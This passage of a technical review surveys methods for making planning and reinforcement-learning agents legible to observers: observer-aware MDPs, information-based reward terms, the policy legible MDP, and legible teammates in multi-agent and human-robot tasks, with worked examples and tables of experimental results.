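| The observer is passive | An observer who helps, blocks or otherwise responds to the agent |
| The agent knows how the observer perceives and reasons | An agent that has to find out what kind of observer it is dealing with |
| The observer sees every state and action | Walls, distance or a limited field of view |
| The agent sees every state | An agent with unreliable sensors, or one that is unsure where it is |
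| The reward depends on the observer only through the observer's belief | A reward for what the observer does |

Together, these assumptions mean that the agent always knows exactly what the observer believes, so it can track that one belief instead of a probability for every belief the observer might hold. It can't do this if, for example, it doesn't know how attentive a pedestrian is.

The crosswalk problem does not fully meet the first assumption, because the pedestrian is walking. Miura and Zilberstein let the pedestrian advance with probability 0.9 at each step, whatever the car does. They admit that this is not strictly true of pedestrians but consider it reasonable for planning, since the car has to adapt to the pedestrian more than the pedestrian has to adapt to the car.

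### When a detour pays

The follower in the two-robot example is not passive either, because it chooses a target. But if it chooses only once, and its choice depends only on its belief, the leader can include the expected penalty for a wrong choice in its own reward. The OAMDP can then model the example, and the leader can calculate when a detour is worthwhile.

Suppose the target is A, and the follower guesses in proportion to its belief after the first move. If the leader goes straight, the follower guesses wrong with probability 0.50. If the leader veers left, that probability falls to 0.12. Let L be the penalty for a wrong guess, measured in steps. The expected total, in steps, is 4 + 0.50L for going straight and 5 + 0.12L for veering. The detour adds one step and reduces the chance of an error by 0.38, so it is worthwhile when L is above 1/0.38, or about 2.6 steps.

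The threshold was 2 steps for a follower that always read the veer correctly. It is higher here because this follower sometimes chooses B despite the evidence. The threshold also depends on the rationality parameter β in the follower's model of the leader.

| β | Belief in A after a left veer | A wrong guess must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 4.3 steps |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.6 steps |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2.1 steps |

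A follower that expects the leader to waste many steps learns little from one wasted step, so the leader should signal only if the penalty for a wrong guess is large. If the follower already gives A a prior probability of 0.8, the veer raises its belief only to 0.97, and the detour is worthwhile only if that penalty is more than about 6 steps.

A designer who knows L, the loss from a mistake, can use the same calculation to set the legibility weight w. If the belief reward is the probability of the true target, the leader makes the right choice when w equals L. With the distance reward, w should be L divided by the square root of 2, so the threshold of 2.6 steps corresponds to the weight of 1.86 found earlier.

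### Adding messages

The 2024 model by Miura and Zilberstein, called Com-OAMDP, lets the agent send a message with each action. Messages may carry a penalty but do not change the physical state. For each type, the observer multiplies the probability of the action by the probability of the message. In their experiments, the observer assumes the agent sends a true message with probability 0.4, a false one with probability 0.1, and no message otherwise.

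Their maze example has five possible goals of different colours and shapes. An agent bound for C moves north-east, which counts against B and D but fits A, C and E equally well. It then sends "green", which counts against E, and later "square", which counts against A, leaving C as the most likely goal.

In another example, a robot sorts rubbish into bins and sometimes drops an item into the wrong one. If a bottle lands in the trash, an observer can't tell whether the robot slipped or classifies bottles as trash. More careful movement might not help, because the robot can't fully control where items land, but a message naming the intended bin can resolve the ambiguity.

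In the two-robot example, a message "A" under these assumptions is four times as likely if the target is A as if it is B, so it raises the follower's belief in A to 0.80. If sending the message carries a penalty of 0.25, it is worth sending when the penalty for a wrong guess exceeds about 0.8 steps. Adding the detour is then worthwhile only when that penalty exceeds about 6 steps, compared with 2.6 when there is no message. Even an unreliable message removes most of the reason to signal by moving if the penalty for sending it is small.

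Messages make the search larger. With nine moves and five messages (including silence), the agent has 45 combinations at every step, and plain UCT has to try each at least once. Miura and Zilberstein split the move and the message into separate choices, so that the search can drop a bad message without testing it with every move. In tests on 60 random mazes and 30 sorting problems, with 10,000 simulations per step, splitting improved the results in some problems, most clearly in sorting, and made them worse in only a few. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete.

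### Observers who see only part of the scene

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) drops the assumption that the observer sees everything. The agent still sees everything and knows what the observer sees, so it can work out the observer's belief, which now covers where the agent is as well as what it wants. The paper shows that this extension includes the original OAMDP with a Bayesian observer as a special case and remains PSPACE-complete.

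The new model also replaces the fixed type with a target variable, which can change at every step. This makes predictable behaviour much easier to model, because the original OAMDP would need a separate type for every possible trajectory. The target variable is now the agent's next action or next state, and the agent's penalty is the probability that the observer's best guess about it is wrong.

In one maze, the observer sees only a single row of cells between the start and three possible goals. An agent heading for the left goal goes to the leftmost visible cell, moves out of sight and then comes back several times before continuing. Each appearance there strengthens the observer's belief in the left goal, and so does each disappearance, because an agent heading for another goal would probably have appeared in the next visible cell. The agent accepts the delay because the observer's doubt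 would otherwise incur a penalty on every remaining step. When the rest of the path is short, the agent doesn't go back.

For the left goal, the best policy for the task alone scores −4.12 on the combined reward, and the observer-aware policy scores −3.59. The discounted task penalty rises from 0.13 to 0.15, which is roughly two extra moves at a penalty of 0.01 per move. For the middle goal, the combined score improves from −3.56 to −3.10, but the task penalty rises from 0.11 to 0.18, or roughly eight extra moves. The agent also accounts for how reliably the observer can see. In another maze, it prefers a longer path with more visible cells when the observer has only a 50% chance of noticing each appearance in a visible cell.

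Rewarding an agent only for what its observer believes can make it abandon its task. In a maze of mostly hidden corridors, an agent rewarded only for predictable actions stayed in one hidden cell and kept choosing "down". The observer believed the agent was somewhere else but predicted "down" correctly every time, so the agent had no reason to leave. Adding the ordinary penalty for each move solved this, because the penalties for staying forever would add up without limit.

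### Legible plans from an ordinary planner

*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* does not use a special search method. It deals with classical planning, where actions always have their expected effects, so it is an alternative to the OAMDP rather than an extension of it. An existing planning program produces up to 200 different plans for the true goal. For each plan, the method calculates the observer's belief after every step and averages the results into a legibility score. It then subtracts a penalty for the plan's length and picks the plan with the best total.

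The method calculates a plan's legibility from the observer's version of the task and its length from the robot's own. In the paper's rescue example, a commander follows a robot on a map that doesn't show the obstacles the robot has detected. The robot chooses a route that keeps away from the other rooms it might be heading for, which makes its destination clearer to the commander but takes the robot over some of the obstacles.

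The paper tests the method on nine standard planning domains, with ten problems from each and four candidate goals per problem. Without a length penalty, the chosen plans were on average 1.54 times as legible as the shortest plans and 2.09 times as long. A small penalty reduced these figures to 1.16 and 1.36, and a penalty ten times as large left almost no gain in legibility. The results without a length penalty varied widely between domains.

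| Domain | Legibility compared with the shortest plan | Length compared with the shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Campus activities | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the blocks and logistics domains, a plan can repeat a loop of actions to make its goal clearer, which explains much of the extra length. In intrusion detection, none of the plans was more legible than the shortest one. These figures assume the observer notices every detail of each action. When the researchers simulated an observer who missed 80% of the details, the legibility ratio fell from 3.08 to 1.15 in logistics but rose from 1.00 to 1.16 in intrusion detection. They suggest that missing details do less harm in domains where some actions serve only one goal, but they could not predict the effect for a new domain.

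## Reward terms that make a learned policy legible

A planner knows how the world responds to each action and can search through possible futures for a legible route. A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards instead, so a designer can make it legible by adding a term to the reward, or by adjusting the action values after training. Both approaches need a measure of how much an action reveals, and that measure determines what kind of observer will find the agent legible.

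### Rewarding information about the goal

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, train a leader alone, without an observer model, for cases where training agents together would be expensive or dangerous. They measure how strongly the leader's actions depend on its goal, rather than predicting a follower's belief.

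Their measure is the mutual information between goal and action given the state, written I(A; G | S). It is how much, on average, seeing the leader's action in a known state reduces uncertainty about the goal. If the leader acts the same way whatever its goal, the mutual information is zero. With two equally likely goals, it is at most 1 bit.

To turn this into a reward, Strouse and colleagues compare two policies. One is π_g, the leader's policy for its actual goal g. The other is the base policy π₀, which averages the leader's policies over all goals, weighted by each goal's probability ρ(g):

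π₀(a | s) = Σ ρ(g) π_g(a | s)

The base policy is what someone who didn't know the goal would expect the leader to do. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the actual policy departs from it in a given state:

KL(s, g) = Σ π_g(a | s) log (π_g(a | s) / π₀(a | s))

The average of this quantity over the goals and the states the leader visits is the mutual information. Since it is an average over the steps of the leader's own episodes, each step can pay its share as a bonus:

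r̃ = r + w KL(s, g)

Here w is the legibility weight, written as β in the paper. A positive w rewards the leader for revealing its goal, and a negative w rewards it for hiding the goal.

An ordinary policy gradient method with this reward would steer the leader towards states where it can later reveal or hide more about its goal. But the bonus also depends on the policy, so it changes as the leader learns. Strouse and colleagues therefore add a second term to the update, w times the gradient of the KL divergence in the current state. When w is positive, this term makes the policies for different goals more distinct.

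The method weights each goal by ρ(g) in every state, which amounts to assuming that the observer has learned nothing from how the leader got there. An exact base policy would weight each goal by how often a leader pursuing it reaches that state.

The two-robot example shows another assumption the method makes about the observer. If the leader veers left for A and right for B, the base policy veers each way half the time, so the leader earns 1 bit for either target, but every trip takes one step longer. The leader can earn the same bit by veering left for A and going straight for B, which adds only half a step on average. This policy beats always going straight if w is above 0.5 steps per bit, and beats veering for both targets at any weight.

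A follower that knows the leader's policy can now read a straight first move as a sign of B, but one that has never met this leader and relies on inverse planning still learns nothing from it. So although the method has no explicit observer model, it rewards the leader for signals that only a follower familiar with its policy may be able to read. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. The mutual information is an upper bound on what a follower can infer, and a follower with little computing power may infer less.

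They also give a version for followers that see where the leader is but not what it does, such as an observer who can't see the torques in a robot's joints. This version uses the mutual information between goal and state. The leader earns a bonus in states it visits more often under its present goal than on average, so the algorithm has to count visits to each state under each goal.

### What a second agent gained or lost

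In the first game, the leader and follower move on a 5 × 5 grid with possible goals in the two top corners. Reaching the correct corner is worth 1 and reaching the wrong one is worth −1. Strouse and colleagues trained leaders with w set to 0.025, 0 and −0.025, then froze the leaders and trained followers that watched them. Each follower used a recurrent network to process the leader's positions and actions.

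Leaders rewarded for revealing the goal moved sideways towards it from the first step. Leaders rewarded for hiding it went up as far as they could before turning, which took no longer. Followers needed about 30% more time to reach the goal when the leader hid it than when the leader revealed it. Hiding leaders also won the race to the goal more often. Leaders with no information bonus fell in between, closer to the revealing ones, so most of the difference came from hiding. These figures use the best of ten followers for each leader because the aim was to estimate how well a capable friend or opponent could do.

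In the second game, each agent must pick up a key before going through one of two doors. The leader can take a key that fits only its own door, which reveals its goal, or walk further for a master key that fits both. The follower starts closer to the doors and will get there first if it learns the goal early. With w at −0.25, the leader learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and followers trained to watch these leaders beat or tied them in far fewer than half of the episodes. With no bonus, or with a bonus for revealing the goal, the leader always took the shortest path, and the follower beat or tied it almost every time.

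The second game shows that the method can teach a leader to give up reward to hide its goal. Neither game tests whether a leader would learn to take a longer route to reveal its goal, because on the grid a revealing route was as short as any other, and in the key game the shortest route already revealed the goal. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses KL divergence, but in a method for teams.

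### Rewarding actions that fit one goal best

The policy legible MDP, or PoLMDP, dates from 2022, with a journal version in 2024. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, describe it as a set of ordinary MDPs, one per goal, plus a new reward. The reward for an action is the probability that someone who saw only that action in that state would assign to the true goal:

r_leg(s, a) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g′(s, a))

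Q_g is the optimal action value for the true goal g, and the sum runs over all candidate goals g′. With target A, the leader's first move earns the following:

| First move | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Veer left | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Veer right | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

These match the follower's beliefs under the Boltzmann model only because the example is symmetric. The Boltzmann model compares each move with the other available moves, whereas this formula compares only the values of one move across goals. Suppose going straight is the best first move for both targets, but A is 4 steps away and B is 6. The straight move then scores 0.88 for A because A is closer. An observer who considered what the leader would do for each target might learn nothing from the move.

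This reward depends only on the present state and action, so standard methods such as value iteration can optimize it. A designer with N goals solves N ordinary MDPs to get the action values, then one more with the new reward. A planner that tracks a Bayesian observer's belief may instead have to distinguish almost every possible history.

The drawback is that the leader can't account for what the follower has already seen. It earns the same reward for repeating a clear signal to a convinced follower as for giving that signal to an uncertain one. Baker and colleagues found that people do remember earlier moves.

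Waste that is the same for every goal also has no effect on the reward, because it cancels out of the ratio. The very wide sweep to the left therefore scores as highly here as under the cost-ratio rule, and the leader would prefer it to the simple veer. The formula has no legibility weight that a designer could use to limit such detours according to how bad a wrong guess would be.

### Does the reward encourage dawdling?

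Because every step earns a positive reward, a leader might earn more by never arriving. Suppose it has veered left towards A and can now wait. Each wait adds one step to the trip whichever target it is heading for, so the score stays at 0.88. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 0.88 / 0.1 = 8.8. The leader would therefore wait rather than finish the trip, which takes four more steps and is worth at most about 3.4 if the reward stops on arrival.

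The leader would not wait if it kept collecting the reward after arriving at A. If the targets are far enough apart, the score at A is close to 1, so each step there earns more than the 0.88 from waiting. Another remedy is to subtract 1 from the score. Each step of waiting then incurs a penalty of 0.12, and the penalties end when the leader arrives.

The reward that Faria and colleagues defined in 2025 has no separate task reward or penalty for each step, so whether an agent gains reward by delaying depends on what happens at the goal. In their team experiments, they stop each run after 600 steps, which limits how long a delay can last but doesn't make it less rewarding. However, teams with a legible leader generally finished at least as quickly as teams with an ordinary one, so the trained leaders can't have been delaying for long.

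A reward that penalises the observer's doubt has a milder form of the problem. Lepers and colleagues found that in a maze where an early move made the observer almost certain of the goal, the remaining rewards were too small to make the agent finish reliably, so they had to combine the legibility reward with a second one.

### How the PoLMDP performed

In simulated tasks of varying complexity, the PoLMDP found solutions faster than competing methods and, according to Faria and colleagues, at the same level of legibility. In the original evaluation, its policies also worked better than the optimal policy as demonstrations for an agent that learned a reward by watching. In a user study, people watched a mobile robot follow a legible policy and tried to infer its goal from its actions. This is a more demanding test than scoring the policy with the formula that trained it, because people bring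 their own assumptions about how robots move.

Faria and colleagues chose the PoLMDP for their later work on teams partly because it doesn't assume that every agent acts legibly. They train the ordinary policies first and then the legible one.

### Adjusting action values after training

Some agents don't have a goal state. A cleaning robot, for example, may patrol indefinitely, and an observer may want to know which kind of dirt it is looking for. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) therefore defines legibility for policies instead of goals. A policy is legible if an observer can tell it apart from the other policies the agent might be following.

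Their observer model is a mirror of the agent. It has the same structure, with states, actions and a set of candidate policies, but it starts with equal probabilities for all the policies because the observer doesn't know which one the agent is following. The agent knows its own policy π with certainty. The cross-entropy between the agent's certainty and the observer's belief therefore reduces to −log P(π | s, a), the negative logarithm of the observer's belief in the true policy after one action. The agent subtracts this, multiplied by the legibility weight, from its ordinary action values:

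Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a) + w log P(π | s, a)

For the leader heading to A, the belief term is log 0.50 = −0.69 for going straight and log 0.88 = −0.13 for veering left. When this term has weight w = 2, the total reward is −4 − 1.39 = −5.39 for going straight and −5 − 0.25 = −5.25 for veering left, so the leader veers left. It does so at any weight above about 1.8.

The agent makes this adjustment when it chooses an action, after training. In a later version of the paper, Persiani and Hellström stress that a designer can therefore change the observer model without retraining the agent. The observer's action values can also differ from the agent's, for example because the observer expects the agent to be rewarded for something else.

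But Q(s, a) still assumes that the agent will follow its ordinary policy from the next step on, so the agent doesn't plan ahead for places where it could signal more clearly, unlike a leader trained by Strouse and colleagues' method, which can. It also makes a new trade-off at every step, and many small detours can add up to a large one.

The first test used a 7 × 7 grid with possible goals in three corners. Agents with ordinary policies walked to a wall next to the goal and followed it. Agents with legible policies chose a wall that didn't also lead to another goal, and for one of the goals they walked through the middle of the grid.

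In the second test, an agent moved along a tunnel 200 cells long and 12 wide, earning a reward of 1 for each cell of its own colour. Hitting an obstacle gave a reward of −10 and ended the run. The researchers trained one network on 30,000 tunnels that each contained a single colour, then used it to calculate action values for each of four colours in the same tunnel, which gave them four policies from one training run. The table shows averages over 200 runs.

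| Legibility weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of available reward, own colour | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Share of available reward, other colours | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Runs without hitting an obstacle | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Observer's average belief in the true policy | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

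The agent avoided other colours without being programmed to, because stepping on them would have been evidence for a different policy. Most of the gain in legibility came by a weight of w = 1, and higher weights mainly made the agent hit more obstacles. Collisions rose from 1% to 5% of runs even at the lowest weight, although Persiani and Hellström consider the losses noticeable only at high weights. In some layouts with a high weight, the agent avoided the other colour so strongly that it never reached its own.

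An average belief of 0.51 is about twice the 0.25 that random guessing among four policies would give, even though the observer in these tests judges each action on its own. An observer who remembered earlier actions could become much more certain. However, the test used the same network for the agent and the observer model, which is the best case for the method. No people took part, and a person watching the tunnel would not have the network's action values to compare.

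Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, repeat these results and present the mirror as a general architecture. It measures legibility by comparing the agent's and observer's beliefs about goals, and predictability by comparing their beliefs about plans. An agent can use the same comparison to choose what to tell an observer in words. In a user study, participants guessed a robot's intention much sooner when it announced the most informative steps of its plan first than when it announced the steps in forward or reverse order. On average, the most informative steps were the ones that directly brought about the goal.

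### Rewarding a fall in uncertainty

A learned policy can also account for the observer's memory. In *Improvement and Evaluation of the Policy Legibility in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) keep a Bayesian belief about the agent's goal, based on its whole path, and reward each action according to how much it reduces the entropy of that belief. Entropy is highest when all goals seem equally likely and zero when the observer is certain. In their maze with six exits, an ordinary agent heading for exit F seemed to be heading for B until step 11, while the agent with the new reward made F clear from about step 8.

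This reward doesn't encourage waiting, because an action that leaves the observer's belief unchanged earns no bonus. Without discounting, the bonuses over a trip add up to the observer's uncertainty at the start minus their uncertainty at the end, however long the trip takes. A discount factor below 1 makes it more rewarding to reduce that uncertainty early.

Entropy measures how sure the observer is, not whether the observer is right. If the target is A, veering left and veering right both reduce the follower's uncertainty by 0.47 bits, even though veering right points to B. Only the task reward favours veering left. The bonus also makes the reward depend on history again, because the same move in the same place can earn different amounts after different paths. Liu and colleagues warn that errors in the belief can even affect whether learning converges.

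### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the designer needs in advance | Use of earlier moves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Probability of each goal | None in the bonus for actions | A KL calculation at each training step, or visit counts if the follower sees only states |
| PoLMDP | Optimal action values for every goal | None | One ordinary MDP per goal and one more for the legible policy |
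| Cross-entropy | A trained policy for each alternative, and the observer's version of each | None | A belief calculation at every decision |
| Entropy reduction | A policy for each goal and a starting belief | Whole path | Learning values that depend on the belief as well as the state |

A mutual-information reward suits a follower that can practise watching the leader and so learn whatever signals the leader has settled on. A person meeting the robot for the first time has had no such practice, so the PoLMDP and the cross-entropy method are better starting points, because they reward moves that fit the true goal or policy better than the alternatives. The cross-entropy method is easier to tune, because the designer can try several legibility weights on the same trained agent.

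## Legible teammates in multi-agent reinforcement learning

The rewards in the previous section train one agent to be clear to an observer who only watches. In a team, the follower also has to act on what it sees, and it may still be learning to interpret the leader's moves. A clearer move helps the team only if it saves the follower more time than the leader loses by making it. Experiments with such teams have found large gains in some tasks and none in others.

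### A bonus for being understood

*Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, by the group that proposed the entropy reward, introduces the Multi-Agent Active Legibility (MAAL) framework. MAAL builds on the interactive POMDP, in which agents model one another, but each MAAL agent tracks only beliefs about goals.

The agent first infers its teammates' goals. It gives every goal the same probability at the start of an episode, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities from each teammate's latest action. Next, it estimates what its teammates believe about its own goal. It can get these beliefs from them directly if the agents train together, but has to infer them from behaviour if they train separately. For example, a follower that turns towards B probably believes the target is B. With several teammates, the agent takes a weighted average of their beliefs, and the designer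 can give more weight to the teammates whose help matters most.

The policy takes the agent's observation, its own goal and its estimate of the others' goals, and returns an action. Afterwards, the agent compares the belief about its goal before and after that action and adds a bonus to the task reward:

r̃ = r + w (D_before − D_after)

D is the KL divergence between the teammates' belief and the truth, and w is the legibility weight, which the paper calls β. The bonus is positive when a move makes the true goal clearer and negative when it misleads. Because the bonus is part of the reward, an ordinary single-agent method such as Q-learning can train the agent.

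### How much the bonus is worth

The formula for D has a problem. Let b be the follower's belief and p the truth, which gives a probability of 1 to the real target and 0 to every other. The paper defines the divergence as

D(b ‖ p) = Σ b(g) log (b(g) / p(g))

This divides by zero for every wrong target, so the result is infinite whenever the follower assigns any probability to a wrong target. The difference between two infinite values is undefined, and the 2024 preprint doesn't explain how the program avoided this problem.

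One solution is to reverse the direction of the divergence. D(p ‖ b) equals −log b(g*), where g* is the true goal. The bonus for a step then becomes w log (b_after / b_before). When the leader veers left towards A, the follower's belief in A rises from 0.50 to 0.88, and the leader earns a bonus of 0.57w.

As with the entropy reward, the undiscounted total bonus for a trip depends only on the beliefs at the start and the end. It equals w log (b_end / b_start), which is 0.69w if the follower ends up certain of A, whether the leader veered or went straight. The early signal gives a larger total only when the bonuses are discounted. With the beliefs given earlier for each quarter of the trip, one step per quarter and γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 0.68w for the veer and 0.55w for the straight trip.

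In the paper's main test there are four exits, so the follower starts with a belief of 0.25 in the true one. The bonuses for an episode add up to at most w log 4, or about 1.39w. Another way to avoid dividing by zero is to keep the paper's direction and replace each zero in p with a small number, but then the largest possible total depends heavily on that number.

| How the program avoids dividing by zero | Largest total bonus at w = 0.01 | Largest total bonus at w = 0.1 |
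|---|---|---|
| Reverse the divergence | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| Replace zeros with 0.001 | 0.038 | 0.38 |
| Replace zeros with 0.0000000001 | 0.16 | 1.6 |

In this test, each move has a penalty of 0.1 and completing the task earns 1. With the reversed divergence and w = 0.01, the bonus for a whole episode is about a seventh of the penalty for one move. It can make the leader choose the clearer of two equally short routes, but it can't justify a longer route unless that route also brings the follower to the exit sooner. With the smallest replacement number and w = 0.1, the bonus could be larger than the reward for completing the task. A designer reusing the paper's weights therefore needs to know which version they belong to.

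The paper also concludes that an agent earns no bonus by walking in a loop if the observer has the same belief every time the agent is in the same place. A follower who remembers the leader's path doesn't meet this condition, because a loop may leave it better informed. The paper's proof also fails when γ is below 1. If one move raises the belief from 0.50 to 0.88 and the next lowers it back to 0.50, the loss comes a step later and counts for less, so at γ = 0.9 the two moves together earn a bonus of about 0.06w. Even with discounting, the total bonus can never exceed w times the divergence at the start, however long the agent circles.

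### Results in the maze

The paper illustrates the idea with a maze version of the two-robot problem, in which the meeting point is one of several exits. For the first five steps, the leader's shortest route to exit B could also be a route to exit C. The follower trails behind until it can tell which exit the leader is heading for, and the two agents take 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer route that shows sooner that it is heading for B, the follower can use a shortcut, and the total falls to 16.

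The Lead-Follow Maze turns this into a learning problem on a grid of 10 × 16 squares with walls and four exits. After each episode, the follower learns which exit was correct and uses this to improve its model of the leader. The researchers trained several methods for 250,000 episodes, with five or six runs of each.

| Method | Score | Training time in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with MAAL | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 1.3 |
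| Independent Q-learning | 0.54 ± 0.03 | 0.2 |
| VDN | 0.49 ± 0.46 | 7.8 |
| QMIX | −0.09 ± 0.30 | 10.3 |
| DQN with MAAL | −0.11 ± 0.13 | 12.8 |
| SARSA with MAAL | −0.19 ± 0.07 | 0.8 |

VDN and QMIX are methods for training a team together. VDN adds up the agents' individual action values to get a value for the team, while QMIX combines them with a neural network. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network, and SARSA is a variant of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one.

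The scores can't be plain sums of the rewards the paper describes, because an agent that earned 1 for finishing and lost 0.1 per move would have to finish in about one move to score 0.89. The scores are safer to read as a ranking, in which Q-learning with MAAL comes first by a wide margin.

This ranking doesn't show how much the legibility bonus contributed, because MAAL also gives the follower an explicit Bayesian estimate of the target. A follower trained by independent Q-learning has to learn that the leader's moves carry information, which is why the independent learners in the two-robot example got stuck. A follower that can interpret moves from the start may avoid this problem even if the leader gets no bonus.

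The tests with SARSA and DQN isolate the bonus's effect better, because the researchers compared each system with the same system at w = 0. The success rate rose from 15% to 20% with SARSA and by 10% with DQN. These gains are much smaller than the main comparison suggests, and both systems still scored well below independent Q-learning.

The bonus made the leader easier to read. In the Q-learning version without it, the follower identified the correct exit in fewer than 70% of episodes and needed nearly half the episode to do so. As w increased, accuracy rose to nearly 100% and the time needed fell by almost half. But the score was highest at w = 0.01 and fell sharply at w = 0.1, even though the follower recognised the goal better.

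The researchers think the larger weight made agents focus on showing their intentions at the expense of the task. This is plausible if the program used a version of the bonus that can outweigh the task reward. With the reversed divergence, however, the bonus could be worth only about 1.4 moves to the leader, so another cause seems likely. The leader's table of action values includes both agents' positions and the target, but not the follower's belief. As with the entropy reward, the bonus for a move therefore varies in a way the table can't represent, and a larger w makes this variation disrupt learning more.

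A second task, with continuous movement, has three agents, six landmarks and several round obstacles. Only the first agent knows which landmark is the target. The second agent can watch only the first, and the third can watch only the second, so an ambiguous route by the first agent can mislead the other two. The best version of MAAL scored −1.39, compared with −1.88 for VDN, the best of the other methods. MAAL combined with DQN also scored −1.88. As in the maze, the other methods had no explicit goal inference, so the gain can't be attributed to legibility alone.

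The researchers designed both tasks so that recognising the goal early would matter, and they say in the preprint that MAAL's performance in other environments is unknown. According to Li (2026) in *The Legibility Methods in Agent Systems*, the 2025 journal version of *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* adds a test in SMAClite, a lightweight version of a benchmark based on the combat game StarCraft. MAAL's win rate fluctuated less there than VDN's, though this doesn't mean it was higher.

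### A legible leader with an ordinary follower

Faria and colleagues tested whether a team benefits if only its leader is legible. They first trained both agents together on the ordinary task, using VDN. They then fixed the follower's policy and retrained the leader with the reward from the policy legible MDP, so that it learned to signal in a way that suited this follower's behaviour. In the tests, the leader knew the order in which the team had to complete a series of goals, and the follower used Bayesian inference to work out the next one. The comparison team's follower inferred goals in the same way, but its leader had an ordinary policy. This makes it a cleaner test of legibility than the comparison between MAAL and independent Q-learning.

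In the first task, two agents had to collect six food items on a grid. Neither could pick up an item alone, so they had to meet at each one. The researchers used seven grid sizes, from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20, and ran each team 250 times on each size with matching starting positions and food sequences. They later removed a few runs on the three smallest grids because the simulator had failed to register a pick-up.

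Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grids. There was almost no difference on the other two, with 38 steps against 39 on the 5 × 5 grid and 54 against 55 on the 8 × 8 grid. Followers of a legible leader also identified the next item sooner, by between half a step and one step per item on grids up to 8 × 8 and by between about 8 and 17 steps per item on the three largest. Faria and colleagues describe this improvement as significant on every grid, but the p-value on the 5 × 5 grid was 0.08, above the 0.05 threshold they use elsewhere.

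They suggest that legibility helps more on larger grids because the leader has more routes to choose from and can pick a more informative one. On the 8 × 8 grid, the follower identified items significantly sooner, but the team finished no faster. The follower may already have been heading in roughly the right direction, or the leader's less direct routes may have used up the time saved by earlier recognition.

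In the second task, two hunters had to catch seven prey in a given order, and the prey always moved to stay as far from the hunters as possible. Each team did 200 runs on each grid, and the results changed in the opposite direction as the grid grew.

| Grid | Steps to catch all prey, legible leader | Steps to catch all prey, ordinary leader | Did the follower identify the next prey sooner with a legible leader? |
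|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | about 90 | about 113 | Yes |
| 15 × 15 | about 135 | about 135 | Yes |
| 20 × 20 | about 315 | about 315 | No |

Where the follower identified the next prey sooner, it saved about 1 to 2.5 steps per prey. Faria and colleagues' explanation is that prey on a large grid have room to escape and gather in clusters. An ordinary leader gives them less time to do this because it heads straight for its target, while a legible leader spends time showing which prey it is after.

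This explanation fits the 15 × 15 grid, where the follower gained information but the team was no faster. It doesn't account for the 20 × 20 grid, where the follower needed about 41 steps to identify the prey with either leader, so the signals no longer helped. This is possibly because a fleeing prey changes position while the leader is signalling, so an approach that singled out one prey a few moves ago may now fit several.

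Faria and colleagues also warn that a transparent leader may give an opposing team time to organise. Their experiment didn't test this directly, because the prey fled from both hunters without trying to work out which prey was the target. Prey that could infer the leader's goal might do better still.

### Signalling only when it helps

For tasks with opponents, Faria and colleagues propose that a leader should switch between legible and ordinary behaviour, for example by heading straight for its target when prey begin to cluster. The leader would need a way to decide when a signal is worth the delay. *Planning with Partner Uncertainty Modeling for Efficient Information Revealing in Teamwork* (Lo, Short and Thomaz, 2020) describes a planner for human-robot teams that makes this decision by predicting what the human will do with the information.

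The planner assumes that the human is unsure of the robot's goal and updates a belief about it by watching the robot. It also assumes that the human expects the robot to act as if everyone already knew the goal, which makes the human a literal observer. For each action the robot might take, the planner predicts how the human's belief will change, what the human will do as a result, and how well the team will perform. The robot chooses the action with the best predicted result for the team. It receives no separate reward for being legible, so the designer doesn't have to choose how heavily to weight legibility.

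Lo and colleagues illustrate the result with an example set in a kitchen. A robot is making dessert while a human cooks the main dish and is about to look for the salt. The robot could explain where everything is, but most of that information would be useless to the human. If the robot needs sugar from the cupboard where the salt is kept, it can take out the salt at the same time and put it where the human will see it. This saves the human a search and hardly delays the robot.

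The planner differs from legible motion in two ways. It signals only if the human doesn't already know the goal and would act differently after learning it. For example, if a robot is delivering boxes of identical parts, it makes little difference whether the human knows which box is coming next. The planner also doesn't assume that an earlier signal is better. If the human won't need the information until later, the robot can wait for a chance to convey it with a smaller detour.

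Waiting to signal can help when a robot is guiding a person along a corridor to one of several entrances, and only the robot knows which. Until they reach the first entrance, the person should walk straight on whatever the destination. An early signal would therefore change nothing, and it would need a large movement because the routes to all the entrances still look much the same. Close to the first entrance, a small movement away from it is enough to show that the robot is going further. Without a signal, a person who expects to go in at the first entrance will stop there and delay them both. The planner looks four seconds ahead, so it predicts this delay in time to prevent it.

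In a user study, participants walked with a robot to a destination that only the robot knew, once with this planner and once with legible motion. They rated this planner as more natural, more socially appropriate and more fluent to work with. They also rated its movements as more predictable and clearer in intent, even though legible motion is designed to make intent clear. Its ratings were equal or higher on all 18 survey items. These ratings are impressions of a single task, which Lo and colleagues chose because early signals are of little use in it. Legible motion might compare better in tasks where the partner needs the information immediately.

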